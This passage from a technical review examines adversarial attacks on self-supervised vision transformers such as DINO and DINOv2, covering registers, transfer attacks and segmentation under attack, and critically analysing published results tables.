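In DINOv2 ViT-L, the added register greatly improved LOST, a method that locates objects without labels. On PASCAL VOC 2007, LOST located 32.2 per cent of objects correctly without registers, 53.8 per cent with the added one and 56.2 per cent with trained ones. Linear segmentation on ADE20k improved only from 48.2 to 49.1 mIoU with either kind of register. Cleaner-looking maps don't always produce better masks. When Jiang and colleagues compared masks made from DINOv2's last-layer map with human-drawn outlines, the overlap was 38.3 per cent without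 registers, 38.9 per cent with the added one and 33.9 per cent with trained ones.

Moving high-norm tokens can block typographic attacks, in which a misleading word placed on an object makes CLIP name the word instead of the object. Jiang and colleagues located the text with a text-recognition program and moved the high-norm tokens onto it, which erased the network's information about those patches. The attack's success rate fell from 50.5 to 7.5 per cent, about the same rate as when they painted over the text. This defence requires knowing which patches to erase, whereas a faint perturbation covers the whole image.

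Against faint perturbations, registers give no protection. Pulfer, Belousov and Voloshynovskiy (2025), in *Robustness Tokens*, attacked DINOv2 in four sizes, with and without trained registers, at a PSNR of at least 40 dB. The table gives the cosine similarity between clean and attacked features on ImageNet after a task-agnostic attack, and the mIoU on ADE20k after an attack on segmentation:

| DINOv2 model | Cosine, no registers | Cosine, registers | mIoU, no registers | mIoU, registers |
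|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 0.09 | 0.01 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| ViT-B | 0.05 | 0.03 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| ViT-L | 0.06 | 0.03 | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| ViT-G | 0.12 | 0.08 | 4.7 | 4.2 |

On clean images, all eight models score between 40 and 47 mIoU. At every model size, the attack turns the features slightly further from their original direction in the model with registers than in the one without, so high patch norms can't be what makes DINOv2 vulnerable. But the massive values move to the registers rather than disappearing, so an attack could still work by disturbing the registers.

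The results for ViT-S, the smallest model, also weaken that explanation. According to Pulfer and colleagues, researchers have observed massive activations in the larger models but not in the smaller ones, yet ViT-S fails just as badly. Whether small models have high-norm tokens depends partly on the definition. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) counts the top 2 per cent of token norms in each model as outliers, so every model has some, even if its token norms are all similar.

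### The largest activations under attack

Pulfer and colleagues also recorded the largest absolute value among the [CLS] and patch tokens in every layer of three ViT-L models, DINOv2, OpenCLIP and DeiT-III, for one image and its attacked version. The attack sharply reduced the largest values in DINOv2 and OpenCLIP. It raised them in DeiT-III, but by a smaller amount and mainly in the last few layers.

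They hypothesise that attacks partly exploit massive activations, but their conclusion presents this as a discovery. One image per model is too little evidence for a discovery. The models also gave opposite results, so no simple rule, such as "attacks remove the massive activations", holds for all three. Even the drop in DINOv2 could result from earlier damage, because a token triggers the register neurons only if it reaches them in roughly its usual form.

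If an attack worked mainly by removing high-norm tokens, removing them directly should do similar damage. Jiang and colleagues removed them in OpenCLIP by setting the register neurons to zero without moving their activations elsewhere, and ImageNet accuracy fell by about 20 per cent. The task-agnostic attack on CLIP described earlier left almost no correct answers. The loss of high-norm tokens therefore probably accounts for only part of the damage, although the two results come from different CLIP models.

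The effect of removing the tokens also depends on the layer. In CLIP ViT-L/14, the massive values emerge mainly in layers 11 and 12, according to *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025). Masking those tokens in the final layer slightly improved retrieval, classification and segmentation. The network seems to depend on them in its middle layers but not in its final one.

Repair experiments support the same conclusion as the removal test. Pulfer and colleagues' defence, Robustness Tokens, returns the largest activations in DINOv2 to normal. In OpenCLIP it seems to push them above normal, yet the features still recover most of their similarity to the clean ones. Apparently, features can be usable without massive activations of exactly the normal size.

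Islam and colleagues looked for a small group of responsible neurons in the supervised ViT-B whose layers they had compared. They marked the most affected neurons in each representation, up to the top 2 per cent, and counted how many different neurons they had marked overall. The number was low in layers 0 to 2, but in layers 3 to 8 it reached 30 to 40 per cent of all neurons when they marked at least the top 1 per cent. The most affected neurons therefore seem to vary widely from image to image, so a small, fixed group is an unlikely cause in that model.

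### Swapping the attention weights

Attention and values change together in all these attacks, so separating their effects requires an intervention inside the network. One suitable method is activation patching, which copies internal vectors from one run of a network into another to test whether the output changes accordingly. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) applies it to a vision transformer that counts objects. Using one image with two objects and another with only one, the experiment transplants the second object's tokens, layer by layer, to test whether the count changes.

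To find out what attention does in an attack, the transplant should contain only the attention weights:

1. Run the clean image and store the matrix A for every layer and attention head. In ViT-S/16 this makes about 2.8 million weights.
2. Run the attacked image and store its matrices in the same way.
3. Run the attacked image again, but replace the result of each softmax with the stored clean weights. The values, MLPs and residual connections continue to work as usual.
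4. Run the clean image with the attacked weights.
5. Compare the output tokens of both mixed runs with those of the clean run.

The two mixed runs can turn out in four ways:

| Attacked image, clean weights | Clean image, attacked weights | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Features recover | Features break | Moved attention drives the feature shift |
| Features stay broken | Features stay intact | Changed values and MLP outputs drive it |
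| Features stay broken | Features break | Either route is enough on its own |
| Features recover | Features stay intact | The damage needs both routes together |

Real results will probably fall in between. In the earlier four-patch example with changed values, the attack lowered the output from 0.53 to −0.18. Putting back the clean weights would raise it to 0.22 and undo 57 per cent of the damage. Inserting the attacked weights into the clean run would lower the output to 0 and reproduce 75 per cent of the damage. The two ways of splitting the change gave the same two shares. Reporting both is therefore better than choosing one, and the gap between them shows how strongly the routes interact.

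In a clean run with attacked attention weights, layer 1 mixes the tokens in the wrong proportions, so the values already differ from the clean ones in layer 2. The experiment should include this change because it is part of the effect of moved attention. Swapping the weights in one layer at a time, while the other layers respond normally, would show where attention matters most.

The experiment also needs three controls. Inserting an image's own attention weights must reproduce its output exactly; if it doesn't, the code is wrong. Inserting weights from a copy of the image with random noise at 40 dB shows how much a slight mismatch degrades the features. Inserting weights from an unrelated photograph shows how much they degrade when the attention doesn't fit the image at all.

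A similar transplant can test the role of high-norm tokens. The researcher replaces only these tokens in the attacked run with their clean versions, as Lovisotto and colleagues did with one token in DETR, and compares the result with restoring the same number of random patches. An attack may move the high norm to a different patch, so the transplant should cover the high-norm positions from both runs, as well as the registers if the model has them.

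Literature searches found no study that has swapped complete attention weights between clean and attacked images. The closest method, in *Harnessing the Computation Redundancy in ViTs to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (2025), randomly drops attention weights or exchanges them between heads while leaving the values unchanged. It also adds clean tokens to each block. The method scrambles the attention weights to create attacks that transfer better, rather than replacing them with weights from clean images.

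The swap takes only a few extra runs per image, and anyone with a public backbone could do it. A stricter test would compute a new attack while holding all the attention weights at their clean values. If that attack still brought the cosine similarity close to zero at 40 dB, stable attention alone could not protect the features.

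## Does self-supervised training make the features harder to attack?

At the attack budgets most studies use, self-supervised training makes almost no difference to how easily the features can be attacked. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) describes a theory that gave some reason to expect a difference. In this theory, supervised networks learn fragile patterns that predict the label on normal images but that an attacker can easily reverse. These patterns seem less useful to a network trained without labels.

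Studies disagree on whether self-supervised training makes features harder to attack. Rando and colleagues found no significant difference in robustness between DINO and a supervised transformer, while Çağatan and colleagues found most self-supervised models more robust than a supervised one. Musso and colleagues report that even a white-box attack failed on 38 per cent of images when the detector used DINOv2.

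### DINO and a supervised ViT-B

Rando and colleagues published the first study of attacks on DINO classifiers in 2022. They compared two DINO models with a supervised ViT-B/16 and a ResNet-50, using ImageNet images (3,000 according to the text, the whole validation set according to the table captions). Besides PGD they used FGSM, which takes one step as large as the budget allows, and C&W, which searches for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. Budgets of 0.001 and 0.03 are about 0.25 and 7.65 grey levels. Accuracy in per cent was:

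| Model | Clean | PGD 0.001 | PGD 0.03 | FGSM 0.001 | FGSM 0.03 | FGSM 0.1 | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ViT-S | 76.8 | 49.6 | 0.0 | 52.4 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| DINO ViT-B | 77.9 | 56.8 | 0.0 | 58.9 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| Supervised ViT-B | 80.2 | 47.7 | 0.7 | 55.1 | 17.3 | 14.5 | 0.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.7 | 43.9 | 0.1 | 47.8 | 8.0 | 24.3 | 7.2 |

Different columns support opposite conclusions. Under PGD at 0.001, DINO ViT-B is 9.1 percentage points ahead of the supervised ViT-B, too large a gap to be chance with 3,000 images. But rounding the pixel values to save an ordinary image file would remove a perturbation this small. At 0.03, PGD breaks both models, and the supervised model classifies only 21 of the 3,000 images correctly (0.7 per cent).

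DINO looks much weaker under FGSM at 0.03, with 1.8 per cent accuracy against 17.3 for the supervised ViT-B, but this probably reflects the attack more than the models. FGSM takes a single step, which can overshoot when it is long. ResNet-50's accuracy rises from 8.0 to 24.3 per cent when the FGSM budget grows from 0.03 to 0.1, although every perturbation allowed at 0.03 is also allowed at 0.1. PGD fools the supervised ViT-B on nearly all the images it still classifies correctly after FGSM.

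The two ViT-B models have the same architecture but come from different repositories, so their training data and augmentation may differ in addition to their use of labels.

### Attacks carried from one model to another

Rando and colleagues also tested each model on perturbations computed for the others, using PGD at 0.03. Rows give the target and columns the source of the attack, with accuracy in per cent:

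| Model under attack | From DINO ViT-S | From DINO ViT-B | From supervised ViT-B | From ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ViT-S | 0.0 | 5.2 | 47.1 | 65.2 |
| DINO ViT-B | 12.5 | 0.0 | 47.8 | 68.4 |
| Supervised ViT-B | 41.1 | 31.4 | 0.8 | 74.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 51.3 | 48.5 | 59.7 | 0.1 |

DINO is the better surrogate. Perturbations computed on DINO ViT-B lower the supervised ViT-B's accuracy by 48.8 points, whereas those computed on the supervised model lower DINO ViT-B's by 30.1. DINO is also a slightly easier target for attacks from ResNet-50, which lower its accuracy by 9.5 points, compared with 5.3 for the supervised ViT-B. Rando and colleagues conclude that self-supervision increases transfer between transformers and convolutional networks in both directions, though they tested only one convolutional network and one supervised transformer.

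Later work also found DINO's features useful to attackers. In *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features*, attacks built on DINO and MAE fooled models with built-in defences on about 17 per cent of images on average. The tests used a perturbation budget of 16/255 because too few attacks of any kind succeeded at smaller budgets to allow a comparison.

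### Eight ways to train a ResNet-50

Çağatan and colleagues tested seven self-supervised methods and one supervised baseline. Most of the methods have public weights only for ResNet-50, so the main comparison uses that convolutional network throughout. It includes 18 attacks that compute a new perturbation for each image and 16 universal attacks, which apply one perturbation to all images. Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, in *Supplementary Material for Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, list the score for every attack. These are ImageNet accuracies in per cent, and the last column gives the share of clean accuracy lost on average over all 34 attacks:

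| Training | Clean | PGD, budget 0.25 | PGD, budget 1 | Mean, per-image | Mean, universal | Lost overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCoV3 | 74.6 | 42.4 | 1.1 | 34.0 | 47.8 | 46 |
| BYOL | 74.6 | 39.6 | 0.7 | 32.9 | 45.8 | 48 |
| VICReg | 71.3 | 42.4 | 1.5 | 33.1 | 41.3 | 48 |
| Barlow Twins | 71.2 | 42.4 | 1.5 | 33.1 | 40.2 | 49 |
| SimCLR | 68.9 | 26.6 | 0.3 | 26.6 | 38.3 | 53 |
| DINO | 75.3 | 25.7 | 0.2 | 27.3 | 41.9 | 55 |
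| Supervised | 76.1 | 35.3 | 0.4 | 31.4 | 38.0 | 55 |
| SwAV | 75.3 | 26.5 | 0.2 | 27.9 | 37.8 | 57 |

The paper states that self-supervised models are "consistently" more robust on ImageNet, but its own scores don't support this. DINO ties with the supervised model overall, doing worse against per-image attacks but better against universal ones. SwAV does worse than the supervised model overall. SimCLR loses a smaller share of its accuracy than the supervised model, but its accuracy is lower to begin with and remains lower under attack, at 32.1 per cent against 34.5.

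The favourable results for Barlow Twins and VICReg may not be independent. Their scores differ by 0.05 points or less on 16 of the 18 per-image attacks, which is surprising for separately trained networks. Those tests may have used the same weights for both.

The table of attack settings gives the budgets 0.25 and 1 without a unit, but they must be grey levels, because PGD at 0.25 leaves DINO ViT-B with 57.9 per cent accuracy, close to the 56.8 per cent that Rando and colleagues measured at 0.001 (0.25/255 ≈ 0.001). Some self-supervised models therefore have a clear advantage at a quarter of a grey level, but it is almost gone at one grey level, where PGD leaves no ResNet-50 above 1.5 per cent.

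Whether DINO is more robust than the supervised model can depend on the architecture. With perturbations of about a quarter of a grey level, DINO is 9 points ahead in ViT-B but almost 10 points behind in ResNet-50. These results therefore don't support a general claim that DINO's training makes features easier or harder to attack.

DINO loses 55 per cent of its accuracy with ResNet-50, 46 per cent with a transformer of similar size and 42 per cent with the larger ViT-B. MoCoV3 loses less with ResNet-50 (46 per cent) than with a similar-sized transformer (61 per cent) or ViT-B (51 per cent). The study includes no supervised transformer, so we cannot tell from DINO's 42 per cent whether training without labels helped.

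Self-supervised methods also differ widely from one another. MoCo's first version loses 71 per cent of its accuracy, the second 52 and the third 46. That range is wider than the gap between the supervised model and any self-supervised one in the table. Çağatan and colleagues partly credit MoCoV3's momentum encoder, a slowly updated copy of the network, for its robustness. But MoCo's first version, the most fragile of the three, also had one.

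### What the average hides

The DINO ResNet-50 keeps 57 to 74 per cent accuracy under five of the per-image attacks (Jitter, TIFGSM, OnePixel, SPSA and TAP). These five account for 68 per cent of its average score over the 18 attacks. OnePixel, for example, changes a single pixel, and withstanding it does not protect the model from an attacker who can use PGD instead.

DINOv2 shows how misleading the average can be. Over all 34 attacks, DINOv2 ViT-B loses 48 per cent of its accuracy, which puts it level with BYOL and VICReg. Yet 20 steps of PGD at one grey level reduce it from 84.4 to 0.75 per cent. MAE keeps 41.6 per cent after one FGSM step at that budget but only 2.7 per cent after PGD. (Its backbone was not frozen, because the MAE developers had partly fine-tuned it for classification.)

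Whether DINO is more robust with ResNet-50 or ViT-B also depends on which universal attacks are included. Across all 16, DINO loses an average of 44 per cent of its accuracy with ResNet-50 and 38 per cent with ViT-B. Without the three versions of FFF, a method designed for convolutional networks that barely affects ViT-B, the losses are 43 per cent with ResNet-50 and 47 per cent with ViT-B. Leaving out ASV as well changes them to 46 and 43 per cent. ASV reduces every transformer in the study to exactly 0.10 per cent accuracy, the rate expected from guessing among 1,000 classes, which may point to a fault in how the attack was adapted.

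### Backbone or head?

A classifier can fail because its features move far, or because its head reacts strongly to a small movement. Çağatan and colleagues tried to separate these causes with two ratios. Here f stands for the backbone's features, l for the head's class scores before softmax, and a prime marks the attacked image:

D = mean(1 − cos(l, l′)) / mean(1 − cos(f, f′))

M = mean ‖l − l′‖ / mean ‖f − f′‖

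D compares how much the class scores and the features change direction, and M compares how far they move. A high ratio means that the scores change more than the features, which suggests that the instability comes from the head. The paper's text interprets high values this way too, but its table labels values above 1.5 "backbone dominant", which contradicts the definition.

With a linear head on frozen features, a regression on both ratios explained between 56 and 85 per cent of the variation in accuracy loss, depending on the dataset. For example, on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, SwAV has a D of 3.1 and loses 79 per cent of its accuracy, while SimCLR has a D of 1.5 and loses 58 per cent. But each regression fits only eight models, and with so few, two unrelated predictors would explain about 29 per cent of the variation on average. DINO also doesn't fit the pattern for D on ImageNet.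 It has a lower D than the supervised model (1.2 against 1.4) but loses more accuracy (67 per cent against 49).

Both ratios can also change while the predictions stay the same. Multiplying all the head's weights and biases by ten makes M ten times larger but doesn't change which class scores highest. Adding a constant to every class score changes D. If an attack changes the scores from (2, 1) to (1, 2), then 1 − cos is 0.2, but if both scores start 10 higher, it is 0.004. So SwAV's M of 17.4 on ImageNet, compared with 3.0 for the supervised model, may partly reflect the scale of its features and head.

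These results all come from a single FGSM step of a quarter of a grey level. Çağatan and colleagues warn that an attack with many steps might exploit the backbone differently. Rando and colleagues attacked DINO using PGD, which takes many steps, at 0.03. In a two-dimensional projection of DINO's features, the attacked images stayed near clean images of their true class, although the classifier got every one wrong. This suggests that the head matters under multi-step attacks too, but such projections distort distances. A task-agnostic attack can turn the features much further.

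Results on other datasets suggest that robustness depends partly on how a model is adapted after pretraining. When Çağatan and colleagues trained linear heads on the frozen backbones, models that lost more accuracy under attack on ImageNet also tended to lose more on the other datasets (rank correlation 0.93). After full fine-tuning, the correlation fell to 0.12 for per-image attacks but was still 0.88 for universal attacks. In segmentation and detection, the self-supervised models had little or no consistent advantage.

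### Why PGD failed on 38 per cent of images

The DINOv2 result of Musso and colleagues stands out, because other white-box attacks on DINOv2 classifiers were far more successful:

| Study | DINOv2 model | Task | Budget and steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musso and colleagues | Size not stated | Real or generated | 8/255, 14 steps | 62% success |
| Pulfer and colleagues | ViT-S to ViT-G | 1,000 ImageNet classes | 8/255 and at least 40 dB, 30 steps | 0.0–0.9% accuracy |
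| Çağatan and colleagues | ViT-S and ViT-B | 1,000 ImageNet classes | 1/255, 20 steps | 0.3% and 0.8% accuracy |

The perturbation budget can't explain the difference, since Musso and colleagues allowed the largest perturbations of the three. Model size is also unlikely to explain it. Their features have 1,024 dimensions, which suggests they used ViT-L. In the tests by Pulfer and colleagues, ViT-L kept only 0.3 per cent accuracy without registers and 0.6 per cent with them.

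Having two classes instead of 1,000 probably explains part of the difference, but not all of it, because the same white-box attack succeeded on every image when the detector used CLIP or Swin. The cues that separate real from generated images may be harder to reverse in DINOv2's features.

Musso and colleagues attribute DINOv2's robustness to its training objectives and registers, which they think make the features stable and the loss surface smooth. Pulfer and colleagues' comparison of models with and without registers is evidence against the role of registers, and the low feature similarity they measured is evidence against general stability. A smooth loss surface would protect a model only if the slope were also shallow, because PGD works best where the gradient stays reliable from one step to the next.

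The attack did more damage than its 62 per cent success rate suggests. It lowered the detector's AUC from 0.83 to 0.32, so the detector usually ranked a generated image below a real one. The test set also contained nine generated images for every real one, and the overall success rate could mask a large difference between real and generated images.

Running the attack for more steps and from several random starts would show whether it had stopped too early. Raising the budget would be another check, because the success rate should approach 100 per cent once the attacker can change the image freely. Musso and colleagues could test the effect of registers by training the same detector on two DINOv2 models of equal size, one with registers and one without.

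DINOv2 did resist transfer attacks. Perturbations computed on CLIP and Swin fooled the DINOv2 detector on only 8 to 10 per cent of images. Perturbations computed on DINOv2 fooled the CLIP detector on 31 per cent and the Swin detector on 28 per cent. This agrees with the weak transfer into DINOv2 at 40 dB.

### A fair comparison

A comparison meant to isolate the effect of labels should use two backbones with the same architecture, size, training images, augmentation and training length. DINO ViT-B and DeiT-B come fairly close, since both were trained on ImageNet and only DeiT-B used its labels. Both backbones should stay frozen, each with a new linear head trained in the same way.

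Comparing models of equal size matters because the effect of size on robustness varies by task. ViT-B withstands tiny perturbations better than ViT-S in both DINO and DINOv2. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* reports the reverse for finding faults in product photographs. With a defence in place, DINOv2 ViT-S did better than ViT-B and ViT-L, and its lead grew under attack. The paper suggests that deeper networks amplify the perturbation, but ViT-S and ViT-B both have twelve layers, so depth can't explain the difference between those two.

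The attack should be PGD with many steps and several random starts, at budgets from one to eight grey levels, on images saved and reloaded as files. An image should count as robust only if it withstands every attack at that budget. If one attack breaks half of the images and another breaks the other half, the average accuracy across the two attacks is 50 per cent, but an attacker who can try both succeeds on every image.

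C&W has no fixed perturbation budget, so an accuracy of 0 per cent doesn't show how large the perturbations had to be. The median size of the smallest successful perturbation would be a better score, because it can rank the models even when all of them eventually fail.

These tests compare classifiers. A comparison of the features themselves should apply a task-agnostic attack to the same two backbones and subtract each backbone's average feature vector before measuring cosine similarity. Each backbone also needs its own reference point, the similarity between unrelated photographs, because a value of 0.2 may mean a complete loss of content in one model and only a partial loss in another.

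## What happens to segmentation built on frozen features?

A linear segmentation head computes one score per class for every patch. For patch i with token zᵢ, the score of class c is

s(i, c) = w_c · zᵢ + b_c

The head's only parameters for class c are the vector w_c and the number b_c. Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks*, train such heads on frozen DINO and DINOv2 backbones. They interpolate the coarse grid of scores to the size of the image and assign each pixel the class with the highest score.

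Suppose the head correctly labels a patch "bus", with a "bus" score that exceeds the "train" score by a margin m. If an attack moves the token by Δz, "train" overtakes "bus" once

(w_train − w_bus) · Δz > m

A token's label can change only if its features move along the differences between class vectors. With 21 classes, these differences span at most 20 of the 384 dimensions in a ViT-S token. A shift in a random direction has on average 5 per cent of its squared length in those 20 dimensions. Features can therefore move a long way without changing the mask, so a low cosine similarity doesn't prove that segmentation has failed.

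If the features of all the patches on a bus shift in the same way, the whole bus can be relabelled "train" with its outline intact. If the shifts differ, the region breaks up. The outline can also move without any patch changing its label. Suppose the "bus" score is 4 points above "background" on a patch just inside the bus's edge and 4 points below on the neighbouring patch outside it. With linear interpolation, the edge runs halfway between the patches' centres. If an attack cuts the lead on the bus patch from 4 to 1, the edge moves by 30 per cent of the distance between the centres, or about 4 pixels with DINOv2's 14-pixel patches.

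### Attacks with and without the head

Pulfer and colleagues compared task-agnostic attacks with task-specific ones, which use a trained head, on PASCAL VOC with frozen DINOv2 backbones at 40 dB. The table gives classification accuracy and segmentation mIoU in per cent:

| Target of the attack | ViT-S: accuracy | ViT-S: mIoU | ViT-B: accuracy | ViT-B: mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 96.3 | 81.4 | 97.0 | 80.8 |
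| [CLS] features | 7.9 | 19.2 | 11.8 | 23.5 |
| Patch features | 0.1 | 11.6 | 0.0 | 7.5 |
| Both kinds of feature | 2.0 | 13.3 | 2.1 | 11.8 |
| Classification head | 0.0 | 19.8 | 0.0 | 14.1 |
| Segmentation head | 40.6 | 9.2 | 43.9 | 8.9 |

The wide blur mentioned earlier lowers the ViT-S score only to 80.3. *Dithering Defense* reports a larger loss, from 79.3 to 71.2, presumably because its blur was stronger. Both losses are small compared with the damage from an attack.

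To compare the two kinds of attack, Pulfer and colleagues define relative efficiency:

η = 100 × (score under task-agnostic attack − clean score) / (score under task-specific attack − clean score)

An attack that does no damage has an efficiency of 0 per cent, and one that does as much damage as the task-specific attack has 100 per cent. For the patch attack on ViT-S, the result is

η = 100 × (11.6 − 81.4) / (9.2 − 81.4) = 97%

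On ViT-S, an attacker who knows nothing about the segmentation head can therefore do 97 per cent as much damage as one who targets it. On ViT-B the figure is 102 per cent, so the attack on the segmentation head was not the strongest possible. Relative efficiency is measured against that attack, and a weak one makes every task-agnostic attack seem more effective. Another table in the same paper gives 11.8 instead of 9.2 for the segmentation attack on ViT-S, which would raise the 97 per cent to 100.

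The choice of optimiser also affects the task-specific score. In *Dithering Defense*, attacks on the segmentation head of a DINOv2 ViT-S lowered mIoU from 79.3 to 10.5 with PGD, 13.5 with MI-FGSM and 21.3 with SIA. SIA's perturbations survive image processing better but are less effective when the image is not processed.

In Pulfer and colleagues' tests, attacks on the segmentation head carry over poorly to classification, but the scores don't support their broader conclusion that task-specific attacks carry over poorly to other tasks. The segmentation attack leaves classification accuracy above 40 per cent, whereas an attack on the classification head lowers ViT-B's segmentation score to 14.1, which is worse than the 23.5 left by the attack on its [CLS] features.

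### Right outline, wrong class

An attack on a classifier can sharply lower the mIoU while leaving the outlines of objects almost intact. Pulfer and colleagues show six attacked photographs with their masks. In four, the attack on the classification head changed the class of the segmented object but hardly changed its contour. In a fifth, the whole mask stayed almost the same.

In the four photographs where only the class changed, the classifier always predicted a related object. The label changed from bus to train, train to bus, sofa to chair and horse to cow. The attack's loss compares the correct class with the highest-scoring wrong class, so it favours such swaps. The patches of a bus probably already have a high "train" score, so a modest shift shared by all of them is enough to change the label. The task-agnostic attack does not favour related classes, and it changed the label from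 bus to bottle and from sofa to motorbike.

Six selected photographs can't show how often outlines survive, and neither can the mIoU. If an attack left every outline perfect but gave every object the wrong class, the background would score 100 per cent and the 20 object classes 0, for an mIoU of 4.8. A mask that labelled everything as background would score a similar 3.6 (75/21) if background covered three quarters of the pixels. Scores this low therefore don't show whether the system still locates objects.

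Merging all object classes into one and measuring its overlap with the annotations would separate the two failures. The difference matters for a robot that only has to avoid obstacles, because it could cope with a bus labelled "train" but not one labelled "background".

### Other datasets, other attacks

ADE20K has 150 classes, including walls, floors and sky. The ADE20K attacks by Pulfer and colleagues, described earlier, reduced the undefended DINOv2 ViT-S's mIoU from 41.0 to 2.8, or 7 per cent of its clean score. ViT-G has about 54 times as many parameters but kept only 10 per cent of its clean score, falling from 46.6 to 4.7.

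Those attacks used the head, so they don't show what a task-agnostic attack would do on ADE20K. Kowalczuk and colleagues tested both kinds. Their task-agnostic method, EmbedAttack, moves the patch tokens as far as possible from their original values in Euclidean distance. For the task-specific attack they used SegPGD, which maximises

L = (1 − λ)/(HW) · Σ_correct Lⱼ + λ/(HW) · Σ_wrong Lₖ

Here H and W are the height and width of the image, and the sums run over the pixels that the head currently labels correctly and wrongly. A wrong pixel can't lower the mIoU further by becoming more wrong, so λ starts at zero and the first steps concentrate on the correct pixels. As λ grows, the loss gives more weight to the wrong pixels, which helps to keep them wrong. The mIoU scores, in per cent, were:

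| Dataset | Frozen backbone | Clean | EmbedAttack | SegPGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADE20K | DINOv2 ViT-S | 42 | 1 | 1 |
| ADE20K | DINOv2 ViT-B | 45 | 0 | 1 |
| ADE20K | DINO ViT-B | 27 | 1 | 1 |
| Cityscapes | DINOv2 ViT-S | 65 | 2 | 1 |
| Cityscapes | DINOv2 ViT-B | 68 | 3 | 0 |
| Cityscapes | DINO ViT-B | 45 | 6 | 6 |
| PASCAL VOC | DINOv2 ViT-S | 83 | 0 | 1 |
| PASCAL VOC | DINOv2 ViT-B | 83 | 0 | 1 |
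| PASCAL VOC | DINO ViT-B | 56 | 6 | 0 |

Access to the head makes almost no difference here, either on street scenes (Cityscapes) or on everyday photographs. But both attacks had a budget of 8/255 without a PSNR limit, so the perturbations could be much larger than at 40 dB. With scores this close to zero, the test can't show which attack would be stronger on a smaller budget.

A task-agnostic attack can be less effective than one aimed at the task head, as results on depth estimation show. Kowalczuk and colleagues trained linear heads to estimate each pixel's distance from the camera. For DINOv2 ViT-S, the typical error rose from 0.49 to 1.54 under EmbedAttack and to 2.60 under an attack on the depth head, a relative efficiency of 50 per cent. For ViT-B it was 36 per cent. The difference from segmentation probably comes from the scoring, because an attacker with access to the head can keep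 increasing a pixel's depth error, whereas a pixel's class is only scored as right or wrong.

### Segment Anything

Segment Anything (SAM) outlines whatever object a user marks with a point or a box. It has a large image encoder, a prompt encoder for the user's mark and a small decoder that draws the mask. Pulfer and colleagues disturbed only the patch tokens of the image encoder, a ViT-H, without using the prompt encoder or the decoder. At 40 dB, the same point or box then produced a visibly different mask.

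SAM assigns no classes, so this failure can't be just a changed label, which suggests that a task-agnostic attack can also damage outlines. But the only evidence is example pictures, and SAM's encoder learned from masks, unlike the purely self-supervised backbones. Measuring the overlap between clean and attacked masks over many images and prompts would show how reliably the attack works.

### From MSN to DINO

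When Pulfer and colleagues showed that perturbations made on MSN ViT-B alter the attention maps of DINO ViT-B, they suspected that segmentation would suffer as well. Their supplementary results include mIoU scores for the same pair of models on PASCAL VOC. All backbones in this excerpt are ViT-B, and the attacks target features at 40 dB:

| Attack computed on | DINO | DINOv2 | MAE | MSN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
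| DINO | 8.2 | 63.4 | 41.7 | 34.0 |
| DINOv2 | 58.6 | 5.4 | 53.8 | 57.9 |
| MAE | 56.5 | 64.3 | 7.4 | 56.0 |
| MSN | 40.0 | 63.7 | 45.7 | 10.4 |
| iBOT | 35.0 | 61.8 | 41.6 | 45.3 |
| Least harmful of all 18 sources | 59.0 | 64.5 | 54.1 | 58.2 |

The attack from MSN lowers DINO's mIoU to 40.0. The paper gives no clean scores for these heads, but the attack from the least harmful source leaves DINO at 59.0, so its clean score is probably at least that high. If the clean score is 59.0, the MSN attack lowers it by 19 points, or about a third, which is 37 per cent of the drop from attacking DINO directly.

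The suspicion about segmentation was justified for this pair, at least on average. iBOT's perturbations lower DINO's segmentation score even further than MSN's do, to 35.0, although they did less harm than MSN's in classification. This may be because iBOT trains its patch tokens directly, which could make its perturbations more harmful in dense tasks, but other differences between MSN and iBOT could also explain the result.

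DINOv2 again resists attacks from other families, with scores between 61.0 and 64.5. These scores aren't comparable with the 80.8 for DINOv2 ViT-B in the earlier table, because the transfer tests use a different head, which joins [CLS] to every patch token. Using the surrogate's segmentation head in the attack strengthens it only slightly. A segmentation attack on MSN leaves DINO at 35.8 instead of 40.0, and one on iBOT leaves it at 34.4 instead of 35.0.

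None of this shows that the altered attention maps caused the damage, since the perturbation also changes the values, and the maps and scores come from different photographs. The head adds a further complication. If it is linear, its score for class c at patch i is

s(i, c) = w_c · zᵢ + u_c · z_CLS + b_c

The [CLS] term is the same for every patch, so a change in [CLS] raises or lowers a class's score across the whole image. The head could then mislabel objects even if the patch tokens had not changed. Comparing the attention shift with the loss in mIoU for each image would show whether the two are correlated. Showing that the attention shift causes the loss would require swapping the attention weights between clean and attacked runs.

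### Masks made directly from attention

An older experiment avoids this problem because it has no segmentation head. *On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers* (Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues, 2021) turned DINO's attention maps into masks and compared them with human annotations on about 1,200 PASCAL VOC photographs. A large enough change in an attention map therefore changes the mask.

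The attacks used perturbations computed on DeiT, a supervised transformer, without access to DINO. After every DeiT layer, a small trained module adapts the tokens to DeiT's classifier, which then makes a prediction from the [CLS] token. The attacks target all these predictions together. DINO's Jaccard similarity for segmentation fell from 42.7 to between 31.0 and 32.5 per cent, depending on the attack.

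This is better evidence of harm to DINO's attention maps than a few pictures, but the attack's budget was 16/255, which allows almost 40 times the squared error of a 40 dB image. Naseer and colleagues don't report how much random noise of this size would lower the score. Even after the attack, DINO's maps overlapped with the objects more than those of the supervised ViT-S/16 that Caron and colleagues tested, which scored 27.3 without an attack. The two experiments may differ in details, though.

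The new method improved little on ordinary attacks. With DeiT-B as the surrogate, it lowered the Jaccard similarity from 32.0 to 31.0. The size of the surrogate made almost no difference with the strongest attack, which gave scores of 31.4, 31.3 and 31.0 for the three sizes of DeiT, although Naseer and colleagues write that transfer to DINO increases well with surrogate size.

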